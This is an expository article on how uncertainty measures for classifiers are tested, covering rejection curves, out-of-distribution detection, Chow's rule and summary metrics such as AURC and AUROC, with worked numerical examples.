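# Testing uncertainty measures by rejection, out-of-distribution detection and human label disagreement

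## What an uncertainty measure claims and why it cannot be checked directly

An uncertainty measure is a rule that turns a machine-learning model's output for one input into a single number, where a higher number means the prediction should be trusted less. This number helps people decide whether to rely on the prediction. For example, a clinic might accept an automatic reading of a scan when the number is low and pass the scan to a radiologist when it is high. Without such a number, wrong answers look just like right ones. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance and may go unquestioned.

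A classifier's answers are easy to check against the labels in a test set, but ordinary test sets don't include the correct uncertainties. Researchers therefore judge uncertainty measures by indirect tests, and the conclusions those tests support depend on which quantity a measure should estimate.

### The quantity behind the number

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs and is trained on labels from people. Each photograph has a true label distribution, p*, which gives the probability of each label for that photograph. The probability of "cat" under p* is close to 1 for a sharp picture of a cat, and near 0.5 for a blurred one that half of all careful labellers would call a dog. The classifier has no access to p*, so its prediction, q, is an estimate learned from the training data.

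To say how bad a prediction is, one needs a loss. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that q gave to the label that actually came up. Averaged over the labels that p* would produce, it splits into two parts:

expected loss of q = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ q)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the expected error that would remain even if p* were known. It is zero when one label is certain and 0.693 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) when two labels are equally likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the error that comes from not knowing p*. It is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. The two terms add up to total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the same split for proper scoring rules, a family of losses under which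 a forecaster does best on average by reporting honest probabilities.

Suppose q gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.693 whatever the true probability p* is, because a 50% forecast has the same loss for either label. If p* is also 0.5, all of that loss is aleatoric, because the photograph is ambiguous and no model could do better. If p* is 0.9, only 0.325 is aleatoric, and a better model could avoid the other 0.368. Neither the forecast nor the expected loss distinguishes these cases.

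Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features. If the classifier receives only a thumbnail, the thumbnail's ambiguity is part of p*. Much of this supposedly irreducible uncertainty may vanish if the classifier receives the full-size photograph instead.

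### Predictor, representation and measure

A single q can express doubt about the label but not about q itself, so it cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. The usual remedy is to produce several predictions, for instance with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that aleatoric uncertainty means many answers are possible, while epistemic uncertainty means many models are possible. Models that all fit the training data will agree near that data and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can be a sign of missing knowledge.

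We can give each member of the ensemble equal weight and represent their disagreement as a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over candidate label distributions. We can also drop the weights and use a credal set, which is just a set of candidate label distributions. A common way to build a credal set is to take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class and include every distribution within those bounds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build both representations from the same predictions to compare them fairly.

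An uncertainty measure is a formula that then turns the representation into one number. For example, two ensembles of three models each might classify the same photograph. The models in the divided ensemble give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while all three in the unanimous ensemble give 0.5.

| Quantity (in nats, except the average prediction) | Divided: 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Unanimous: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
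|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for "cat" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.448 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.245 | 0 |
| Upper minus lower entropy of the credal interval | 0.368 | 0 |

The two ensembles have the same average prediction, so the entropy of that average, the standard measure of total uncertainty, is the same for both. Mutual information, which does differ between them, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members, here 0.693 − 0.448 = 0.245. The measure for the credal set is the highest entropy in the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 (0.693, at 0.5) minus the lowest (0.325, at either end), which is 0.368.

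These figures have a concrete meaning. Suppose that one of the three divided members is exactly right and that each is equally likely to be the one. Then forecasting the average costs, in expectation, 0.245 nats more than forecasting with the right member would. If instead the truth may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the most that the average forecast can waste is 0.368. (The entropy difference has this worst-case reading here because the average is exactly 0.5; it does not have it in general.)

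The choice of representation can also reverse which of two inputs looks more uncertain. For example, four models might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on one photograph and 0.85, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.15 on another. Mutual information is higher for the second photograph (0.270 against 0.184), so the second looks less trustworthy, but the credal difference is higher for the first (0.368 against 0.270). The rankings differ because the credal difference depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities, while mutual information depends on all four.

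A test result therefore depends on the predictor, which determines the answers and hence the errors, on the representation of its uncertainty, and on the measure computed from that representation. If a research group reports that credal sets with an entropy difference beat ensembles with mutual information, the advantage may come from the measure, the representation, or a better-trained network that made fewer mistakes.

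### What a score of zero means

Both measures give the unanimous ensemble a zero, but its epistemic uncertainty is zero only if p* is 0.5. If p* is 0.9, every member is wrong in the same way and the true epistemic term is 0.368, yet both measures still give zero. They depend only on how much the members disagree, so they can't detect an error that all the members share.

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) fitted several popular methods to a large sample from a known probability curve. The models were too smooth to follow part of the curve. In that part, the ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier (a Bayesian method that places a probability distribution over functions) made confident, wrong predictions with low reported uncertainty. Evidential deep learning, in which one network directly outputs a second-order distribution, reported high uncertainty where it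 fitted well.

Uncertainty measures are also hard to check because researchers disagree on what they should estimate. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the main positions. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the spread of the plausible models, which can be small when the model is too simple for its task. Others define it as the actual excess loss of the deployed predictor, which can be small by luck in a region where the model has seen no data. The paper proposes averaging the excess loss over every true function that the data leave plausible, so that neither a poor fit nor a lucky guess hides the uncertainty. The choice of definition matters for testing because a measure may estimate one of these quantities well and another badly.

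### What one label can show

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the test label is "dog". The test records an error, but a correct forecast of 0.7 should fail three times in ten. The test records the same error whether p* for "cat" is 0.7, in which case the forecast was perfect and a less likely label came up, or 0.05, in which case the forecast was badly wrong.

Averaging over thousands of test inputs gives a good estimate of the average loss. It also shows whether the model is calibrated, meaning that among all the inputs where it gives a label 70% probability, that label turns up about 70% of the time. But it does not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to what the model has not learned. Johnson and colleagues use a coin to show why. A calibrated model may forecast 50% heads because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish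 two kinds of coin with opposite biases. If each coin is flipped once, about half the flips come up heads in either case.

Flipping each coin twice reveals the difference. The two flips match half the time if the coins are fair, and 82% of the time if half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. In the second case the chance of two heads is 0.41 instead of 0.25, and the gap of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the true probabilities around the forecast of 0.5. Johnson and colleagues prove that, in general, a model calibrated at predicting pairs of independent labels also yields the correct variance of p* around its own prediction. This requires a second label for each input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out that the vast majority of datasets have only one, so training on pairs amounts to using the same label twice. The two copies always agree,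 so the model can learn total uncertainty but not its parts.

More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considered intervals that should contain the true label probability of a new input, say 90% of the time, whatever process produced the data. She proved that if no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, the average length of these intervals has a lower limit that does not depend on sample size. Where the true probability is 0.5 for every input, her formula gives a limit of 0.9 for a 90% interval, out of a possible length of 1.

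If p* changes smoothly across inputs, the labels of neighbouring inputs can replace repeated labels for a single input. The estimate is only as good as this smoothness assumption, which we cannot fully check with one label per input either.

The remaining option is to generate data for which the correct uncertainties can be computed. Wizgall and colleagues did this by keeping the input columns of 13 real tables and generating the target values from random functions and noise they chose. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the expected excess loss. This is about as direct as a check can be, but it covers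 only the prediction of numerical values, and the correct uncertainties depend on the kinds of function the researchers chose. The ranking of the methods did stay broadly stable across the three kinds they tried.

### The logic of a proxy test

For real data with one label per example, researchers use proxy tests, which are tasks whose results they take as indirect evidence of an uncertainty measure's quality. Hofman and colleagues attribute this practice to the lack of an observable baseline. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 survey of methods for language models, takes the same view and treats every score as a proxy for a chosen target. The default target is whether the answer is correct, but others include whether the answer is based on the supplied text and whether the question was clear enough to answer.

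If an uncertainty measure is good, the model should make more errors on inputs with high scores than on inputs with low scores, or the high-scoring inputs should include more unfamiliar material. Researchers can test for this, but passing doesn't prove the measure is good, because a flawed measure might pass too.

An experiment with wine shows how easily that happens. Wizgall and colleagues trained their 17 methods on chemical data about white wines and tested whether the epistemic scores could pick out red ones. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random red wine scores higher than a random white one, so guessing would give 0.5. Several methods reached about 0.98, but so did the plain statistical distance of a wine from the training data, which uses no predictions and no estimate of p*. A method could therefore do well on this task by measuring distance from the training data, even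 if its score contained no information about how far q was from the truth.

They then compared only red and white wines that lay equally far from the training data. The two methods that had best tracked the correct epistemic uncertainty in the synthetic benchmark fell from about 0.98 to 0.53 and 0.55. A neural ensemble, sixth on the original task, came first with 0.67. Both versions tested whether unfamiliar wines get higher uncertainty scores, but which method looked best depended on which unfamiliar wines were used.

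Failing a task does not prove that a measure is bad either, unless there is a separate reason to think a good measure would do well on it. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ideal score for separating two sources of inputs depends only on how common an input is in each source, not on labels. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty can therefore do worse on this task than a score that estimates something else.

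Proxy tests are still useful. When the test task is the job the score will do, the result is direct evidence about that job, so someone who wants to detect foreign inputs should test detection on the kind of foreign input they expect. Success on a task is weaker evidence that the measure captures uncertainty in general. The same caution applies to average log loss and calibration error, which researchers also use because they cannot observe the true uncertainty. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that good results on these metrics need not mean better decisions.

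Four tests are common in this literature. The rejection test progressively removes the most uncertain inputs and checks whether accuracy on the rest rises, which researchers plot as an accuracy–rejection curve. Out-of-distribution detection adds inputs from a different source than the training data and checks whether they receive higher scores. The human disagreement test uses inputs labelled by many people and checks whether scores are high where the labellers differ. The fourth test uses the same repeated labels as a stand-in for p* and checks whether the scores are highest for the inputs with the most avoidable error, or regret.

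## Drawing an accuracy–rejection curve

In the rejection test, a trained classifier predicts a label for every input in a labelled test set, and these predictions stay the same throughout. The uncertainty measure gives each prediction a score. A researcher sorts the inputs by score, rejects the most uncertain one and computes the accuracy on the rest. She keeps rejecting the next most uncertain input and recomputing the accuracy until one input remains. Plotting these accuracies against the share of inputs rejected gives the accuracy–rejection curve.

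Suppose the test set has ten inputs, numbered from 1 (most certain) to 10 (least certain), and the classifier gets inputs 3, 8 and 10 wrong.

| Rejected | Kept | Errors among the kept | Accuracy | Expected accuracy if rejecting at random | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
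| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 1 |

Rejecting a wrong prediction raises accuracy, and rejecting a correct one lowers it unless no errors remain. With three inputs rejected, the only error left is number 3, and accuracy is 6/7, or 0.857. The next four rejections all remove correct predictions, leaving number 3 as one of three. Accuracy falls to 0.667, which is worse than with no rejection, then jumps to 1 when number 3 is rejected. A single confident mistake can therefore lower a long stretch of the curve.

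### What to compare the curve with

If the researcher rejected inputs at random, the kept inputs would be a random sample of the test set, so their expected accuracy would be 0.70 however many she rejected. Any one random order gives a jagged line, but the average over many orders is flat. An uncertainty measure is useful for rejection only if its curve lies above this flat line.

The best possible curve comes from rejecting the three errors first. For a classifier with accuracy a, the best curve at a rejected share s is a/(1 − s) until s reaches 1 − a, and 1 from there on. The worst curve comes from rejecting the seven correct predictions first, which lowers accuracy to 0. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, require any performance measure to reach its maximum when the system rejects exactly the errors, and its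 minimum when it rejects exactly the correct predictions.

An uncertainty score usually can't achieve the best possible curve, because drawing that curve requires the labels. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on sharp photographs and 55% of the time on blurred ones, and the test set has equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, so the best possible curve reaches 1 after 25% rejection. But if nothing distinguishes one blurred photograph from another, no score can pick out the ones the classifier will get wrong, and the best it can do is reject the blurred photographs first. On average, this gives an accuracy of 0.817 at 25% rejection and 0.95 at 50%, after which the curve is flat. A better uncertainty measure would not close the remaining gap, which comes from chance in the labels.

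### Chow's rule

The best order for rejecting inputs without seeing their labels goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule and how its error rate relates to its rejection rate.

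The rule uses the conditional expected loss of a prediction, which is the loss to expect for this particular input:

r(x) = Σ p*(y | x) · ℓ(y, h(x)), summed over all labels y

Here h(x) is the label the classifier predicts for input x, and ℓ is the loss from predicting h(x) when the label is y. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, r(x) is the probability that the prediction is wrong. Chow's rule is to set a loss c for abstaining, accept the prediction when r(x) is below c, and reject it when r(x) is above c.

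Accepting an input adds r(x) to the expected loss, and rejecting it adds c. Each decision affects only its own input, so choosing the smaller of the two every time minimizes the total. If a misread scan costs a clinic 500 euros and a radiologist's reading costs 50, then c is 50/500, or 0.1, and the clinic should accept the model's reading only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right.

Chow considered only the case where all errors have the same loss, but the argument works for any loss. With unequal losses, the order of rejection can differ from the order of confidence. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1. For a patient with an 8% chance of being ill, the better prediction is "healthy", with an expected loss of 0.8. For a patient with a 30% chance, it is "ill", with an expected loss of 0.7. The first prediction should be rejected sooner because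 its expected loss is higher, even though the classifier is 92% sure of it and only 70% sure of the second.

The same expected loss determines the order if the user sets a target instead of a cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare three versions of the problem:

- In the cost version, the user sets the cost of abstaining and minimises the total expected loss.
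- In the fixed-risk version, the user sets the highest acceptable selective risk (the average loss on the accepted inputs) and maximises coverage.
- In the fixed-coverage version, the user sets the lowest acceptable coverage and minimises the selective risk.

They prove that one kind of rule solves all three. It accepts inputs with r(x) below some threshold, rejects those above it, and accepts those exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. The reason is easiest to see when coverage is fixed. Suppose a rule accepts an input with an expected loss of 0.4 and rejects an equally common one with an expected loss of 0.1. Swapping the two lowers the risk without changing coverage, so the original rule was not optimal. Such a swap is always possible unless the rule accepts inputs in order from lowest to highest expected loss.

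For example, take three equally common kinds of input with expected losses of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. If the selective risk may not exceed 0.15, the best rule accepts all of the first two kinds and a random 40% of the third. The average loss on the accepted inputs is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40)/2.4 = 0.15, and coverage is 2.4/3, or 80%. The same rule is optimal if the user instead asks for 80% coverage, or if abstaining counts as a loss of 0.40, although in the latter case accepting any share of the third kind would be equally good. The threshold is 0.40 even though the risk limit is 0.15, because the inputs with lower expected loss bring down the average.

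The proof holds for any fixed classifier, not just the best one, so it applies to the imperfect models that researchers evaluate. Franc and colleagues also show that constructing the optimal rule doesn't require the values of r(x), only a score that puts the inputs in the same order, which they call a proper uncertainty score. Each point on an accuracy–rejection curve comes from solving the fixed-coverage problem with the measure under test in place of r(x).

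An uncertainty measure therefore scores best on this test if it ranks inputs by expected error from all causes. An ambiguous photograph with p* = 0.5 should be among the first rejected, even if the classifier predicts p* exactly and has no epistemic uncertainty about it.

### From a rule to a test

If the class probabilities were exactly right, you could draw the curve without labels. A prediction with an expected loss of 0.15 would be wrong 15% of the time, so counting the inputs at each level of r(x) would give the error rate at every threshold. Chow's 1970 paper makes this point by deriving the error rate directly from the rejection rate. In practice, the classifier has only its estimate q of those probabilities, so you need labels to measure the error rate.

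*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a classifier that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time when it predicts "cat" but only 60% of the time when it predicts "dog". A single threshold treats these two predictions alike, while a stricter threshold for "dog" can reject the "dog" prediction and keep the "cat" one.

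The curve can also be used to check the estimates, which might be wrong. Hühn and Hüllermeier (2008) used it this way in *FR3*, for a rule-based classifier that produced two uncertainty scores. The conflict score was high when the rules supported two classes at once, and the ignorance score was high when no rule covered the input well. Rejecting by conflict raised accuracy on all 30 data sets they tried, and rejecting by ignorance raised it on all but one.

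The curve can also help in choosing a classifier. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, tested five classification methods on real and simulated gene-expression data. On one simulated problem, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate without rejection and a random forest about 85%, but the random forest was more accurate at 50% rejection. They recorded 43 cases of crossing curves in 90 experiments. When curves cross, the better classifier depends on how much rejection the user can accept. A user with a fixed rejection rate can choose the classifier that is most accurate at that rate, and a user with a required accuracy can choose the one that reaches it with the least rejection.

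In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between coverage and accuracy in learning a classifier that can reject inputs. They gave an algorithm for the noise-free case, in which some rule makes no errors on the inputs it accepts. Their paper introduced the term "selective classifier" for a classifier together with its rejection rule.

### Choices in drawing the curve

The horizontal axis can show either the share of inputs rejected or the threshold on the score. The threshold is a poor choice for comparisons because the same threshold can reject different shares of the inputs under different scores. In Hühn and Hüllermeier's results on a data set about eucalyptus trees, accuracy at a threshold of 0.1 was 92.9% with the ignorance score and 70.8% with the conflict score. But only 23.6% of the inputs remained with the ignorance score, compared with 65.9% with the conflict score. When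 a stricter threshold reduced the conflict score's share to 21.7%, its accuracy rose to 89.5%, so most of the 22-point gap came from comparing different amounts of rejection.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, make the same criticism of curves that plot accuracy against a confidence threshold. Two networks with different temperatures (a setting that makes all of a network's probabilities sharper or flatter) have different numbers of inputs above any given confidence. They recommend plotting accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, which they describe as less sensitive to temperature. With more than two classes, temperature can still change this curve by changing the order in which predictions are rejected. Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to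 1. A prediction with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 then goes from 60% to 70% confidence, and one with 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 goes from 55% to 75%, so the first is now rejected before the second.

**Ties.** Many inputs can have the same score. Mutual information, for example, is zero whenever all members of an ensemble agree. Unless the researcher deals with ties, their order depends on the sorting software and often on the order of the data file. Suppose numbers 7, 8 and 9 in the ten-prediction example had the same score. With two inputs rejected, accuracy would be 0.875 if number 8 (an error) were rejected first among the three, and 0.75 if number 7 or 9 were. The fair value to plot is the average over the three possibilities, 0.792. This is also the expected accuracy of a system that breaks ties at random, as the optimal rule does.

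**Other losses.** Accuracy counts every error equally. If some errors are worse than others, or the model predicts a number instead of a class, the researcher can plot the average loss on the kept inputs, where lower is better. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that studies of numerical prediction often use the mean squared error. The choice of loss can change whether rejection seems to help. If the errors at places 3, 8 and 10 have losses of 5, 1 and 1, the average loss is 0.70 before rejection and 0.714 after three rejections. Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.857 over the same steps, but the average loss also rises because the error with loss 5 remains and is averaged over fewer inputs.

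**Unbalanced classes.** When one class is rare, accuracy can rise because the system rejects the cases that matter most. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier detects 6 of them, misses 4 and raises 2 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94%. If the 20 most uncertain predictions include 5 of the detected patients, 2 of the missed ones, both false alarms and 11 correctly classified healthy patients, rejecting those predictions raises accuracy to 97.5%. But recall, the share of ill patients that the classifier detects, falls from 6 in 10 to 1 in 3 among the accepted patients.

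Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, propose plotting recall and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) against rejection. They tested this on 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of whom had a malignant one. At high rejection rates, accuracy rose while precision and recall both fell. Whether a fall in recall is harmful depends on what happens to the rejected patients, since a doctor who examines all of them may still find the malignant tumours.

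Hasler and Fischer (2024), in *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)*, plot the number of each kind of correct and wrong prediction at every rejection rate. In their simulated example, with about 80 ill and 160 healthy people, accuracy hardly changed until 70% of the cases were rejected and then rose steeply. The plot of the counts showed that the rise came from a sharp drop in the number of healthy people classified as ill.

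Some systems have no score to sort by. Hendrickx and colleagues note that some rejection methods let the user set only a cost, and that a model which learns to predict and reject at the same time may need retraining for every point on the curve. A researcher may be able to plot only a few points for such systems.

### How the curve misleads

An accuracy–rejection curve depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000, taking logarithms, or applying any other increasing transformation leaves the curve unchanged. This makes it possible to compare measures with different units. Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for using the test in *CreINNs*, a paper on networks that output credal sets, because their uncertainty values are not directly comparable with those of an ensemble. But the test also ignores whether the scores are the right size.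 Imagine a classifier that is 99% confident on half of its inputs, where it is right 70% of the time, and 90% confident on the other half, where it is right 55% of the time. Rejecting the less confident half raises accuracy from 62.5% to 70%, so the curve looks good even though the classifier is badly overconfident on both halves. Checking whether 99% confidence means a 1% chance of error requires a separate calibration test.

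Accuracy at the right end of the curve is computed from very few inputs. With 10,000 test inputs, 99% rejection leaves only 100. If the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points on the full set and 2.2 points on those 100, so a two-point difference between measures at that end could easily be due to chance. In an extreme case from Hühn and Hüllermeier's weather data, the strictest conflict threshold raised accuracy on one set of 422 sunshine measurements from 52.6% to 86.6%, but kept only 3.8% of them, about 16. Rejecting by ignorance lowered accuracy on only one data set, which was also small, with 48 cases, of which the threshold removed six.

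Averaging many curves does not remove this problem if they all come from the same few cases. Nadeem and colleagues had only 62 people in their colon cancer data. They split these people into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, did this for ten different splits and averaged the 100 curves. Each curve came from about six people, so its points at high rejection depended on only one or two of them. The curves from their simulated experiments were much more reliable because each experiment had 10,000 test cases.

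Nadeem and colleagues also draw every curve as ending at 100% accuracy for 100% rejection. That endpoint is a convention, since a system that answers nothing has no accuracy, and even a random score reaches it. A practical remedy is to stop the curve at the highest rejection rate anyone would tolerate and show how much the remaining curve varies when the test inputs are resampled. Fischer and Wollstadt, for example, treat the range where the system accepts at least 80% of the inputs as the important one.

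Neither a rise nor a dip in the curve settles whether the uncertainty estimates are valid. Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues write that the curve rises steadily when the estimates are valid and stays flat when abstention is random. But the curve can also rise when the score picks out errors only slightly better than chance. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on 1,000 photographs, and someone ranks the photographs by file size. If 110 of the errors are in the half with the smaller files, rejecting that half raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.82. In a small test set, even a perfect ranking by expected loss can produce dips, because some low-risk predictions turn out wrong by chance.

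Condessa and colleagues measure how much better than chance a rejection is by dividing the ratio of errors to correct predictions among the rejected inputs by the same ratio in the whole test set. Random rejection therefore scores about 1. The file-size ranking scores 1.13 at 50% rejection (110 errors to 390 correct among the rejected, against 200 to 800 overall), and the ten-prediction example scores 4.67 with three inputs rejected. The score is useful only for comparing systems that reject the same share of inputs because, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, it favours rejecting very little. In the ten-prediction example, rejecting only number 10 gives an infinite score because it removes an error and no correct predictions, but two of the three errors are still in the accepted set.

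## Reducing the curve to one number

Comparing 13 uncertainty measures on six datasets would produce 78 accuracy–rejection curves, so researchers usually reduce each curve to one number. They can do this in several ways, and the choice can change which of two measures scores better.

The ten predictions with errors at places 3, 8 and 10 are enough to show the disagreement. Measure A produced this order, and measure B orders the same predictions with the errors at places 2, 9 and 10. The last column of the table shows measure A's order if the classifier also got the input at place 9 wrong.

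| Summary | Better if | Measure A (errors at 3, 8, 10) | Measure B (errors at 2, 9, 10) | Measure A with an extra error (3, 8, 9, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | higher | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AUARC | higher | 0.813 | 0.776 | 0.792 |
| AURC | lower | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.095 |
| Normalised AURC | lower | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
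| Error-detection AUROC | higher | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.833 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | higher | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.120 |

### Areas under the curve

AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. Most papers plot the error rate instead, with coverage on the horizontal axis, and report the area under that risk–coverage curve, AURC. If R_k is the share of errors among the k most certain inputs, then

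AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, uses this sum but, where scores tie, replaces R_k with its expected value under a random order. For measure A the ten error rates add up to 1.865, so AURC is 0.187. Since accuracy is one minus the error rate, AUARC computed at the same points is 1 − AURC and gives the same information. Some papers, such as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), call it AUACC, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve.

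Papers differ in how they compute the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range from 1/n to 1, which would give measure A 0.191 instead of 0.187. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, but on small test sets it is a reason not to compare AURC values across papers.

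AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the ranking. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the error rate, here 0.30. A perfect ranking still has an AURC above zero, because 30% of the predictions are wrong and some of them must be accepted once coverage passes 70%. The lowest possible AURC is 0.065 for the ten predictions, and (1 − a) + a · ln a for a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a.

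Excess AURC subtracts this best value from the AURC. Normalised AURC also divides by the gap between the random and best values, so 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. Measure A's normalised AURC of 0.52 means that it closes a little less than half of the gap, though possibly no score could close all of it.

### Why confident errors dominate AURC

An error at place k has no effect on the error rate while the system accepts fewer than k inputs. Once the system accepts it, it adds 1/k to R_k, 1/(k + 1) to R_(k+1), and so on down to 1/n. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

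(1/n) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

With ten inputs, an error contributes 0.293 at place 1, 0.193 at place 2, 0.143 at place 3, 0.034 at place 8, 0.021 at place 9 and 0.010 at place 10. Measure A's errors, at places 3, 8 and 10, add up to 0.143 + 0.034 + 0.010 = 0.187.

Compared with measure A, measure B moves one error from place 3 to place 2 and another from place 8 to place 9. The first move adds 0.05 to AURC, and the second removes only 0.0125. In general, moving an error from place k + 1 to place k adds 1/(nk), so a one-place move changes AURC far more near the top than near the bottom.

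The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 inputs, one error at place 10 contributes about as much as 340 errors around place 9,800. The most confident 1% of inputs carry 5.6% of the total weight, and the most confident 19% carry half of it.

### Scores for the ranking alone

The error-detection AUROC is the chance that a random error has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct prediction. Three errors and seven correct predictions make 21 pairs. Measures A and B both order 15 of these correctly (2 + 6 + 7 for A and 1 + 7 + 7 for B), so both have an AUROC of 15/21, or 0.714.

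Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, use the prediction rejection ratio. They assume that an oracle, such as a human expert, answers every rejected input correctly, and they plot the remaining errors as a share of all inputs. Random rejection gives a straight line from the error rate down to zero. The ratio is the area between this line and the measure's curve, divided by the area between the line and the best possible curve. For measure A, the areas under the random line, the measure's curve and the best curve are 0.15, 0.105 and 0.045, so the ratio is (0.15 − 0.105)/(0.15 − 0.045) = 0.43. When every error counts the same, the ratio equals 2 · AUROC − 1, which is the AUROC rescaled so that random is 0 and perfect is 1.

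Malinin and colleagues wanted a replacement for AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve for finding errors. A random score has an AUPR equal to the error rate, so AUPR can rise because the classifier is worse. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their single networks had an error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 48.2%, while an ensemble of 100 networks had an error rate of 6.2% and an AUPR of 43.9%. The rejection ratio instead rose from 84.6% for the single networks to 86.8% for the ensemble.

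They describe the ratio as independent of classification performance, which is true of its scale, but a worse classifier can still get a better ratio. In the last column of the table, the classifier makes one more mistake, yet every summary that adjusts for accuracy improves: AUROC, the rejection ratio, excess AURC and normalised AURC.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed the same effect with a real network. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and changed its most uncertain correct predictions into errors. Changing 300 of the 10,000 predictions lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.3% and raised AUROC from 93.7% to 98.1%. The altered network was no better at any rejection threshold. Only AURC ranked the networks correctly, worsening from 0.438% to 0.605%. A research group could therefore raise its AUROC by making its classifier worse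 on hard inputs.

### AUGRC

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) proposes a summary, AUGRC, that depends on accuracy but gives confident errors less weight. It replaces selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. At coverage c, this is c times the selective risk. AUGRC is the average generalised risk over all coverages.

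An error at place k now contributes (n − k + ½)/n², which falls by 1/n² from each place to the next. With ten inputs, the contributions run from 0.095 at place 1 to 0.005 at place 10. Measure B ranks one error at place 2 instead of 3, which adds 0.01, and another at place 9 instead of 8, which removes 0.01, so the two measures tie at 0.105.

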